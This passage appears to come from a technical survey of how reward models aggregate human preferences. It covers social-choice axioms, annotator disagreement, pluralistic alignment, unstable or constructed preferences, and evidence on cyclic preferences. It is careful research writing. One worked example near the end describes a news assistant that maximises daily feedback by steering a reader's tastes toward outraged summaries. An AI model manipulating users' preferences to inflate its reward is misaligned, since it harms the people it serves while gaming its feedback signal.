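| A | 80 | 90 | 170 | 10 | 0.84 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 0.39 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 51 | 71 | 31 | −0.04 |

Everyone prefers D to C, because D is more accurate and equally detailed. But D gets the lower reward, because the fitted model subtracts 0.038 for every point of accuracy. The model also violates majority consistency, because equal weights on detail and accuracy would have reproduced the majority's ranking of A, B, D, C.

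Annotators' choices don't record how much better one response is than another. A and B each beat C two-thirds of the time, although A has 60 more points of detail than C and B has only 10 more. A weight on detail that suits B would make A's reward far too high, so the fit lowers it by penalizing accuracy, of which A has the most. The penalty also ranks C above D, but this adds little to the loss. The two responses differ by a single point, so the loss on that comparison is 0.71, compared with 0.69 for equal rewards. If the model could assign each response's reward independently, D would rank above C.

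Both axioms can still fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have a suitable limit. But the polynomial construction needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree two to 112 for degree ten, so the result doesn't mean that a very flexible model will fail on a particular small set of responses.

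Ge and colleagues found that fitting linear rewards to majority votes ensures majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No linear method that uses only majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality, which is a drawback of the majority labels that Xiao and colleagues recommend. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that satisfies both axioms, but it searches over rankings rather than minimizing an ordinary training loss. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the loss and changed the data. If comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses are always the same distance apart, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail. The distances are unequal in the example above, where A and C are 72 points apart but C and D are only one point apart, so the pair with A has far more influence on the weights.

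Hollender and Kraiczy argue that respecting unanimous preferences matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a developer wants a response that does better on all of them to score higher. It may matter less with many annotators, because they rarely all agree.

### What richer features can and cannot fix

In most reward models, a large network turns the text into an embedding, and a small final part turns the embedding into a score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how the embedding affects disagreement. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward, so a coarse embedding hides some disagreements that a finer one would expose.

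They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal model that knows every preference rate. Let $\bar p$ be the true rate for a pair and $\tilde p$ the average rate over all pairs that look the same to the embedding. The excess loss is then exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the embedding throws away. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single score.

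In Condorcet's example, suppose the embedding consists of one yes-or-no feature that A and C share, so the model can't tell them apart. Against B, A wins two-thirds of the time and C wins one-third, which averages to one half, so equal rewards fit everything the embedding can distinguish. The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. Adding a second feature that separates A from C removes the embedding loss, but the preferences the model has to fit now form a cycle. The best rewards are still equal, and the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

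Dong and colleagues prove that their lower bounds on the two terms move in opposite directions as the embedding gets richer, and conclude that an intermediate size can be best. The example gives a reason to doubt this conclusion, because the total loss didn't change. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction the coarser one made, and the final part can compute any function of it, the best achievable loss can't rise, because the final part can ignore the new features. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot dialogues, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size, but with embeddings of this kind, that pattern must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting. It is safer to conclude that a larger network can reduce the embedding loss but can't make a single score represent a cycle of preferences.

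### How much annotators disagree, and why

Developers often publish only one combined judgment per comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators favored different responses and at least one annotator's preference was more than slight.

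| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per comparison | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Comparisons with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Comparisons with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| *Share of diverging comparisons that involve:* | | |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
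| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, so agreement in both datasets is modest.

The percentages can't be added together because one disagreement can have several causes. For example, annotators can disagree about both the length and the accuracy of the same response. Assuming that errors and unclear requests never overlap gives a minimum for the disagreements that involve neither, which is 66% in MultiPref and 54% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues report a higher figure, with individual predilections influencing over 75% of disagreements, but they count unclear requests among those predilections.

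Most of the remaining disagreements concern style and can hardly be called differences in values. Disputes closer to moral values appear in MultiPref, where 20% of disagreements involve a choice between two ways of refusing a request. HelpSteer2 has no disagreements of this kind, so the share depends heavily on which prompts a dataset contains.

These estimates are also rough. The researchers read at most 150 disagreements from each dataset and inferred the reasons from the texts, without asking the annotators. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A preference for short answers could also be temporary.

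Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices aren't enough to determine why annotators disagree. An even split can come from two camps with fixed opinions, from people choosing at random, or from people who consider the responses tied and pick one only because the form requires it.

Asking the same annotators twice separates the first case from the others. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the probability that two different annotators disagree on a comparison, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Then

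$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement, from 0 for none to 1 for two equal camps that never waver. In Condorcet's example, two random annotators disagree about A and B 44% of the time. If there are three fixed groups, nobody contradicts an earlier answer, and $\tau$ is 0.89. If everyone moves among the three moods, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, and $\tau$ is 0. Letting annotators answer "tie" or "can't say" then reveals how many choices the form forced.

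Saravanan and colleagues tested these formulas only on synthetic data. The method also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, apart from the annotator's lasting views. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency would make $\tau$ look too large.

Ordinary reward models barely reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its rewards for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training a policy on such a reward would push it toward one side's preference almost as strongly as toward a consensus.

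### One policy for people with different rewards

A developer who wants one policy for everyone has to decide what it should maximize. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and argue for maximizing the average reward across users. They illustrate the difficulty with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types:

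| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want detail | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Users who want brevity | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Users who want balance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each type chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, medium beats each of the other two in 50.3% of comparisons. A standard reward model or DPO therefore ranks medium first, as the Borda result implies, even though medium has the lowest average reward.

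Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons don't determine the average reward across annotators. Shirali and colleagues propose two changes to DPO's loss that use information about annotators. The first needs only pairs of choices by the same person. It uses them to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person, then corrects the predicted win rate accordingly. This improves on DPO but is still an approximation.

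Their second loss needs a label from every type on every comparison, and it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. If $\Delta_u$ is the amount by which type $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y)}{P(\text{all choose } y')} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

The sum in the exponent is the average reward gap multiplied by the number of types, which is the quantity the developer wants. When long summaries are compared with medium ones, the three types' reward gaps are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1. All three types agree on long 6.9% of the time and on medium 2.5% of the time. Long therefore wins 73% of the unanimous comparisons, even though medium gets slightly more of the individual choices.

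The drawback is that the other 91% of these comparisons go unused. For long against short summaries, 98% go unused. Shirali and colleagues study losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities the two policies give them. They prove that, with more than three types, any such loss that finds the best policy given enough data must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer who trains the policy directly on preferences must therefore choose between a method that finds the best policy given enough data (consistency) and one that uses its data well (sample efficiency).

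They tested the second loss by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Anthropic's comparison data, relabeled by three simulated types of annotator with different preferences for response length. The resulting policy's ranking agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for DPO. But the researchers redrew the three labels for each pair until all three matched, so the experiment doesn't show how much discarding data would hurt the results. The method also depends on annotators making mistakes in exactly the way Bradley-Terry predicts. If users who want detail always chose the longer response and the others never did, there would be no unanimous comparisons to learn from.

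### Keeping the rewards apart

The conflict disappears if the developer first trains a separate reward model for each type of annotator. The developer can then average the rewards, relabel the comparisons with the average and train a policy as usual. This uses all the data, but it takes more training and storage, and the developer has to know which annotators belong together. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, when rewards are linear in known features and some further conditions hold, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of types, but one is not.

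Averaging also requires a common scale. If one type of annotator makes half as many careless mistakes as another, the Bradley-Terry model gives that type larger reward gaps, and so more influence on the average, even if those annotators care no more about the result.

A developer who can't identify types can still keep viewpoints apart by using a distribution over reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a set of reward functions that splits on each pair in the same proportion as the annotators, and trains a separate policy on each function. Three reward functions, one for each ranking, reproduce Condorcet's table exactly, but no set can reproduce the earlier cycle with rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, because no mixture of rankings can.

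The proportions also don't show which viewpoints people hold. A population split evenly between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A divides 50–50 on every pair, and so does one split evenly between B > A > C and C > A > B. A set of rewards could therefore match the data perfectly even if nobody holds any of the opinions it represents.

Separate policies help only if the developer can tell which one a user wants. Otherwise, a single policy can vary its responses to reflect the population. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses pairwise data to infer which population shares are possible, then trains a policy to respond in proportion to them. A setting moves the policy toward the Condorcet winner instead.

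Pursuing either goal means giving up some of the other. If 60% of users want one answer and 40% want another, a policy that gives the answers in those proportions satisfies a random user 52% of the time, while always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of users. The proportional policy gives the minority its preferred answer 40% of the time, though, and the majority policy never does. The developer could measure the split more precisely by collecting more comparisons, but would still have to decide which policy is fairer.

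## The view that many annotations are not stable preferences

A developer who has to choose between always giving the majority's answer and dividing responses 60–40 assumes that users really want the answers they picked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded judgments express no settled preference at all. They describe annotator $a$'s preference about an item $x$ as

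$$\theta_a(x) \in \{0, 1, \varnothing\}.$$

For a comparison, 1 and 0 stand for preferring one response or the other, and $\varnothing$ for having no preference. The recorded answer, $r_a(x,c)$, also depends on the conditions $c$, such as the wording of the question, the order of the responses and the time of asking. An annotator with no preference still has to choose a response, and nobody can tell from a single click whether it came from the preference $\theta$ or the conditions $c$.

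If such clicks are common, a better preference model doesn't help. Suppose 20% of annotators have a settled preference for A over B. The other 80% have none, but B is longer, and they pick the longer response 70% of the time. A wins 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44% of comparisons. A reward model, a general preference model and a separate reward model for each type of annotator would all learn that B is better, and adding annotators would only make the 44% estimate more precise.

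The damage depends on what sways the undecided annotators. If they picked at random, A would win 60% of comparisons and still rank first, but by a smaller margin. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They object that a random utility model can't distinguish this person from one who has no preference and is reacting to the wording.

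### Answers without opinions

The idea goes back to Philip Converse, a political scientist who compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarize his 1964 study, the answers on several issues were so weakly correlated that many people seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

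In other cases people care about the subject but have no ready answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that they construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, shows how arbitrary these considerations can be. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they explained their choice by differences between the stockings that did not exist.

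A reward model fitted to those choices would score the rightmost pair about 1.4 points higher than an identical pair. Developers can cancel this bias by showing responses in random order, but that doesn't remove a bias toward length or a confident tone, because these are properties of the response itself.

People's stated preferences can also depend on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90 because winning is likely, then bid more for the second gamble because the prize is larger. If annotators did this with responses, a reward model trained on comparisons and one trained on ratings would rank the same responses in opposite orders. Each dataset could be free of preference cycles, so the inconsistency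 would show only when the two were compared.

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold their choices. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of responses and then explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

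This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. A person can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one again. Some participants who reported no swap still wrote explanations that matched the original response. And ordinary annotation records the first choice, which the swap doesn't affect. It is more worrying that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, though that could also reflect stable differences between people.

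### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the annotators did not see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset records choices between two responses, and *PluriHarms* contains no model responses.

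Ghafouri and colleagues compared embeddings of the prompts to find similar items. For each annotator, they kept pairs of rated items with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences.

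| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one annotator | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs that differ by at least 15 points | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The figures in the PRISM column are hard to reconcile with each other. A median can exceed a pooled rate if a few consistent annotators supply most of the pairs, but that wouldn't explain the average difference of 23.7 points. Even if all 547 consistent pairs differed by 14 points, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by 63 points on average to produce that figure. The 44 that the researchers examined closely differ by only 35.

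The median of 56.4% may be high because annotators were scoring different responses to the same prompt. An appendix analyzes a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and finds a similar inconsistency rate, 54.9%. This pool may include pairs of different responses to the same prompt, since PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four responses each, enough for as many as 48,066 such pairs. The pool's inconsistency rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the required similarity is 0.60 or 1.00, as one would expect if the scores differed because of the responses rather than the prompts. Annotators have good reason to score different responses differently, so the claim that a typical PRISM annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time is poorly supported.

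The 19.9% figure has a milder version of the same problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 also have identical responses.

### The 44 repeated responses

The cleanest cases are the 44 pairs in which one annotator gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by what they thought had gone wrong:

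| Category | Pairs | Example of one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the response | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the question |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a statement about leaders of insurrections |

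These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so all 44 pairs were bound to be inconsistent. The pairs also aren't independent, since three different ratings of one greeting can produce three pairs.

The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of the content. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a reasonable preference about it, so all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, fell into this category. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that a non-attitude can produce the same scores as a very unstable constructed preference.

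Some of the repeats may have been rated at the same time. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM shows two responses sampled from the same model, and for a simple greeting the two can be identical. The annotator would then have set two sliders for the same text on one screen. A large difference between the ratings would still be odd, but it would suggest carelessness or confusion about the task more than a change of mind.

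### The same request in different words

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether wording affects judgments. Their 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers considered three pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected one prompt to seem more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

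For the equivalent pairs, 70.8% of ratings differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

That annotator's scores are hard to defend, but the prompts may not be equivalent to everyone. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. The model may therefore have written two similar prompts to differ in harm. On average, annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so many may have noticed the same difference in meaning.

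For the four pairs that were meant to differ, a large gap can be a sign of careful reading. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 27% of these 392 observations (about 106) differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. The headline figure includes all of them among its 240 inconsistent pairs. Counting them as consistent lowers the rate for PluriHarms from 35.7% to about 20%. Only 31 observations differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

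Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to equivalent items.

### Does inconsistency favor one side?

Random mistakes would mostly shrink the gaps between rewards, so the argument needs evidence that unstable judgments lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues report such a lean in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

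$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same size}}.$$

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive.

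But the ratio compares judgments of different prompts, not repeated judgments of the same prompt, and PluriHarms by design includes milder and more harmful requests on similar subjects. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between them gets a higher ratio than one who rates all the prompts on a theme alike.

The upper limit of the scale can also produce the reported pattern. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts in a harmful theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five other prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict annotator sees the same differences but rates every prompt 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100, so their ratings for the harmful theme are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The lenient annotator's ratio is 0.27 and the strict one's is 0.04, although both are perfectly consistent. Dividing by each annotator's general variance doesn't remove the effect, because the limit compresses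 ratings in the harmful theme more than the rest. Part of the correlation could therefore be an artifact, though this doesn't prove that all of it is.

The same weakness affects the most quoted result, the abstract's claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure may combine both filters.

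Some flips are also unsurprising because the two halves differ by 13 points on average and the dataset favors borderline prompts. Filtering this way selects stricter annotators, whether or not their preferences are more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

### Replies to defenders of current practice

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a richer statistical model, such as one that estimates how noisy each annotator is, to absorb the inconsistencies, because different failures need different remedies. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and fix the form or screen annotators where the task causes confusion. Lowering an annotator's weight treats all these cases alike. Their argument is a good reason to collect more information about each answer.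 It doesn't depend on the disputed lean toward permissive ratings, which they also cite against the statistical approach.

The researchers argue that averaging over many annotators doesn't remove errors caused by shared reactions to wording. They reject inattention as a full explanation of inconsistent annotations because the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and because they vary with the type of content. But someone can pass a check and still hurry through some content, such as a greeting. The researchers also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict inconsistency. This makes it difficult to screen out unreliable people in advance, but it provides little evidence about momentary lapses.

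They propose repeating 5% of items, which would add $250 to a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings. They expect human judgments to remain important for safety and personalization even if developers rely more on automatically checked rewards. They concede that it is still unknown how common the problem is overall and how it affects trained models. They also accept that preferences are probably stable in many comparisons where one response is clearly better.

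### Asking people to choose again

An annotator's rating of a response can change without changing which response they choose. If they rate a response 87 the first time and 54 the second, they would still choose it both times over one they rate 30. An annotator who rates every response more generously on one day than another can also give inconsistent ratings without reversing any comparisons. Since RLHF normally uses comparisons, repeated choices are better evidence than repeated ratings of how stable its data is.

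Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed all attention checks departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The rate was higher when the comparison involved more trade-offs. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same comparison would differ 32% of the time.

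Some of these changes may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to use fewer factors over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. A developer might want to follow changes that come from careful thought and ignore those caused by tiredness, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

In the closest test on language model responses, a small one, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons in total after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same", so those who didn't repeat a preference had not always reversed it. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 10 percentage points either way. The researchers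 responded by testing their models only on the "much better" judgments.

Agreement between different people limits how random their choices can be. The InstructGPT annotators disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time. Under the assumptions of the formula from Saravanan and colleagues, people contradict themselves no more often than they contradict each other, so these annotators would have reversed their own choices at most 27.4% of the time on average. Most of their choices were therefore repeatable, though they could still have reflected a shared bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

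A clearer question may also produce steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. However, the ratings measured similarity rather than preference, and one point is a quarter of the scale's range. Ghafouri and colleagues would count a change that large relative to the range as inconsistent on a 100-point scale, but their guidelines accept a one-point change on a five-point scale.

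The results of tests that compare ratings with choices depend on similar details. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) converts the ratings of two responses into a verdict of "response 1", "response 2" or "equal" and checks whether it matches a direct ranking. An annotator who gives both responses the same rating and then ranks one higher counts as inconsistent, although they have only broken a tie. In a preference reversal like those Lichtenstein and Slovic described, the annotator would have to choose the response they rated lower.

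In Wu's experiments, flipping 16% of the labels at random halved the average reward gap in a small reward model, and flipping 33% did the same in a larger one. Accuracy fell much less. If noise halved every gap exactly, a developer could undo the effect on the policy by halving the weight of the KL penalty. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage, almost destroying the signal. But that test reversed every close comparison, whereas an undecided annotator would get about half of them right.

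### Should preferences be the target?

Some critics think preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable enough to measure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject what they call the preferentist approach, the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying them. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards.

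A user might reliably prefer a medical answer that says their symptoms are harmless. A perfect preference model would give that answer a high score, but a standard for medical advice could require the system to mention a serious possibility. The standard would justify overriding the preference even if the user were neither confused nor inconsistent.

The proposal still has the measurement problem, because someone has to find out which standards people accept. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, which is close to what Converse found. Negotiation might help people form considered views, but the outcome could also depend on who takes part and how the organizers frame the question.

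Another difficulty arises when the system changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ describes the person's current preferences. The system's actions can change $\theta$, so the same event can have a different value before and after the change.

For example, suppose a news assistant writes one summary a day for ten days. The reader initially gives a balanced summary 1 point and an outraged one 0. After two outraged summaries, their tastes change, and they give outraged summaries 3 points and balanced ones 0. Always writing balanced summaries earns 10 points, while always writing outraged ones earns 0 points for two days and then 3 a day, for a total of 24. Even if each day's feedback is perfectly accurate, a system that maximizes the sum of the points given each day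 will therefore change the reader's tastes, although the original reader would have given every one of those summaries 0.

Judging everything by the reader's initial preferences would also count against a tutor who gets a bored student interested in mathematics. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases and finds that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

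## Do individual people have cyclic preferences?

A person whose tastes change can still have a consistent ranking at any given moment. A score that depends on the person and the moment could represent those tastes, so a developer could keep the reward model and add noise or hidden states to it. But if one person at one moment prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no score can represent those preferences, however many states it depends on. Evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences would therefore be a much better reason to drop the score than disagreement between people is. Almost all the evidence on whether they do comes from choices between gambles.

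### Why observed cycles prove little

Choices between A and B, B and C, and C and A can come out in eight ways, and two of them are cycles. Someone who answers at random therefore produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

Someone with a fixed ranking can produce just as many cycles. Suppose an annotator ranks the responses A, B, C but picks the lower-ranked one in 10% of comparisons between neighbors and 30% of comparisons between A and C. The annotator then has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24.3% chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and a 0.7% chance of producing the opposite cycle, for a total of 25%.

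An annotator whose ranking changes between choices can produce even more cycles. If they pick one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example at random for each choice, each choice agrees with the majority cycle two-thirds of the time. Their three choices then form that cycle with probability 8/27 and its reverse with probability 1/27, for a total of one third.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest, but teaches in a different building each day. She follows a consistent ranking every time, but her majority choices over a term form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. A second professor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices follow an order, but no mixture of rankings could produce these rates,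 because his rates for A over B, B over C and C over A (0.9, 0.9 and 0.3) add up to 2.1, above the limit of 2.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. A modern version runs from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, and neighboring gambles differ by only 1/24 in probability. Someone who ignores such small differences will choose the bigger prize between neighbors but may prefer the better odds between the first and last gambles, making their preferences cyclic.

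Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that people could have cyclic preferences. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed his data and found that only one of the violations of transitivity was statistically significant.

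Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether each person's choices could have come from a mixture of rankings. With up to five options, this is possible if and only if, for every three options A, B and C, the rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to no more than 2. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded this limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues also analyzed data from more than 20 other studies. Of 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people, 12 exceeded the limit and four did so significantly, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. However, pooling can hide cycles in individuals' preferences, so the pooled results are weak evidence about any one person.

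They then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets of five, which gave 54 datasets. Only two datasets showed a significant violation, both from the same student. Another 23 met every condition exactly, whereas none of 1,000 randomly generated sets of choice rates did.

Counting cycles would have given different results. The researchers grouped each student's answers into 20 rounds, each containing one choice for every pair, so every dataset contained 200 triples. The two datasets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles. Another had 55, slightly more than the 50 expected from random choice, but was compatible with a mixture of rankings.

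That last case also shows that passing the test means only that transitive preferences could have produced the choices. Someone who flips a coin for every choice passes, because a population split evenly between a ranking and its reverse would produce the same 50% rates.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, argued that earlier researchers had found few cycles partly because they lacked a theory of which options to offer. They started from a mathematical paradox. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

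- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y two-thirds of the time, and Y pays more than lottery Z two-thirds of the time, but Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. That rule makes sense for, say, a fund manager whose bonus depends on beating a rival.

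One hundred students judged 11 such triples twice. In the ten triples other than the control, 26.5% of the answer patterns were cycles. That is close to the chance rate, but the students repeated their patterns more often than chance would predict. Random answering would produce the same pattern both times in about 125 of 1,000 cases, and about 31 of those would be cycles. Butler and Pogrebna found 366 repeated patterns, including 117 cycles. Students who changed their answers less often also produced more cycles, which is hard to explain if most cycles came from carelessness.

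Most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction the paradox predicts. For the lotteries above, the most common pattern was to prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. About 60% of all answers to this triple were cyclic in one direction or the other. Butler and Pogrebna had expected two opposing tendencies, because they also modeled the lotteries on ones known to make people reverse their preferences. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people can have cyclic preferences than that they choose the lottery most likely to win.

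The students also ranked all three lotteries at once. When they had chosen Z over Y as a pair, they ranked Z above Y only 47% of the time. By comparison, 68% of all pairwise choices stayed the same when the pair was repeated. So collecting rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may change the preferences people express as well as hiding any cycles.

### Separating mistakes from changes of mind

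Repeated cycles could still come from repeated mistakes on one difficult pair. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, handles this with a "true and error" model. The researcher asks each question twice within a short session and assumes that the person's true preferences stay the same during it. Two different answers to the same question then mean that one was a mistake. If the error rate is $e$, the answers differ with probability

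$$2e(1-e).$$

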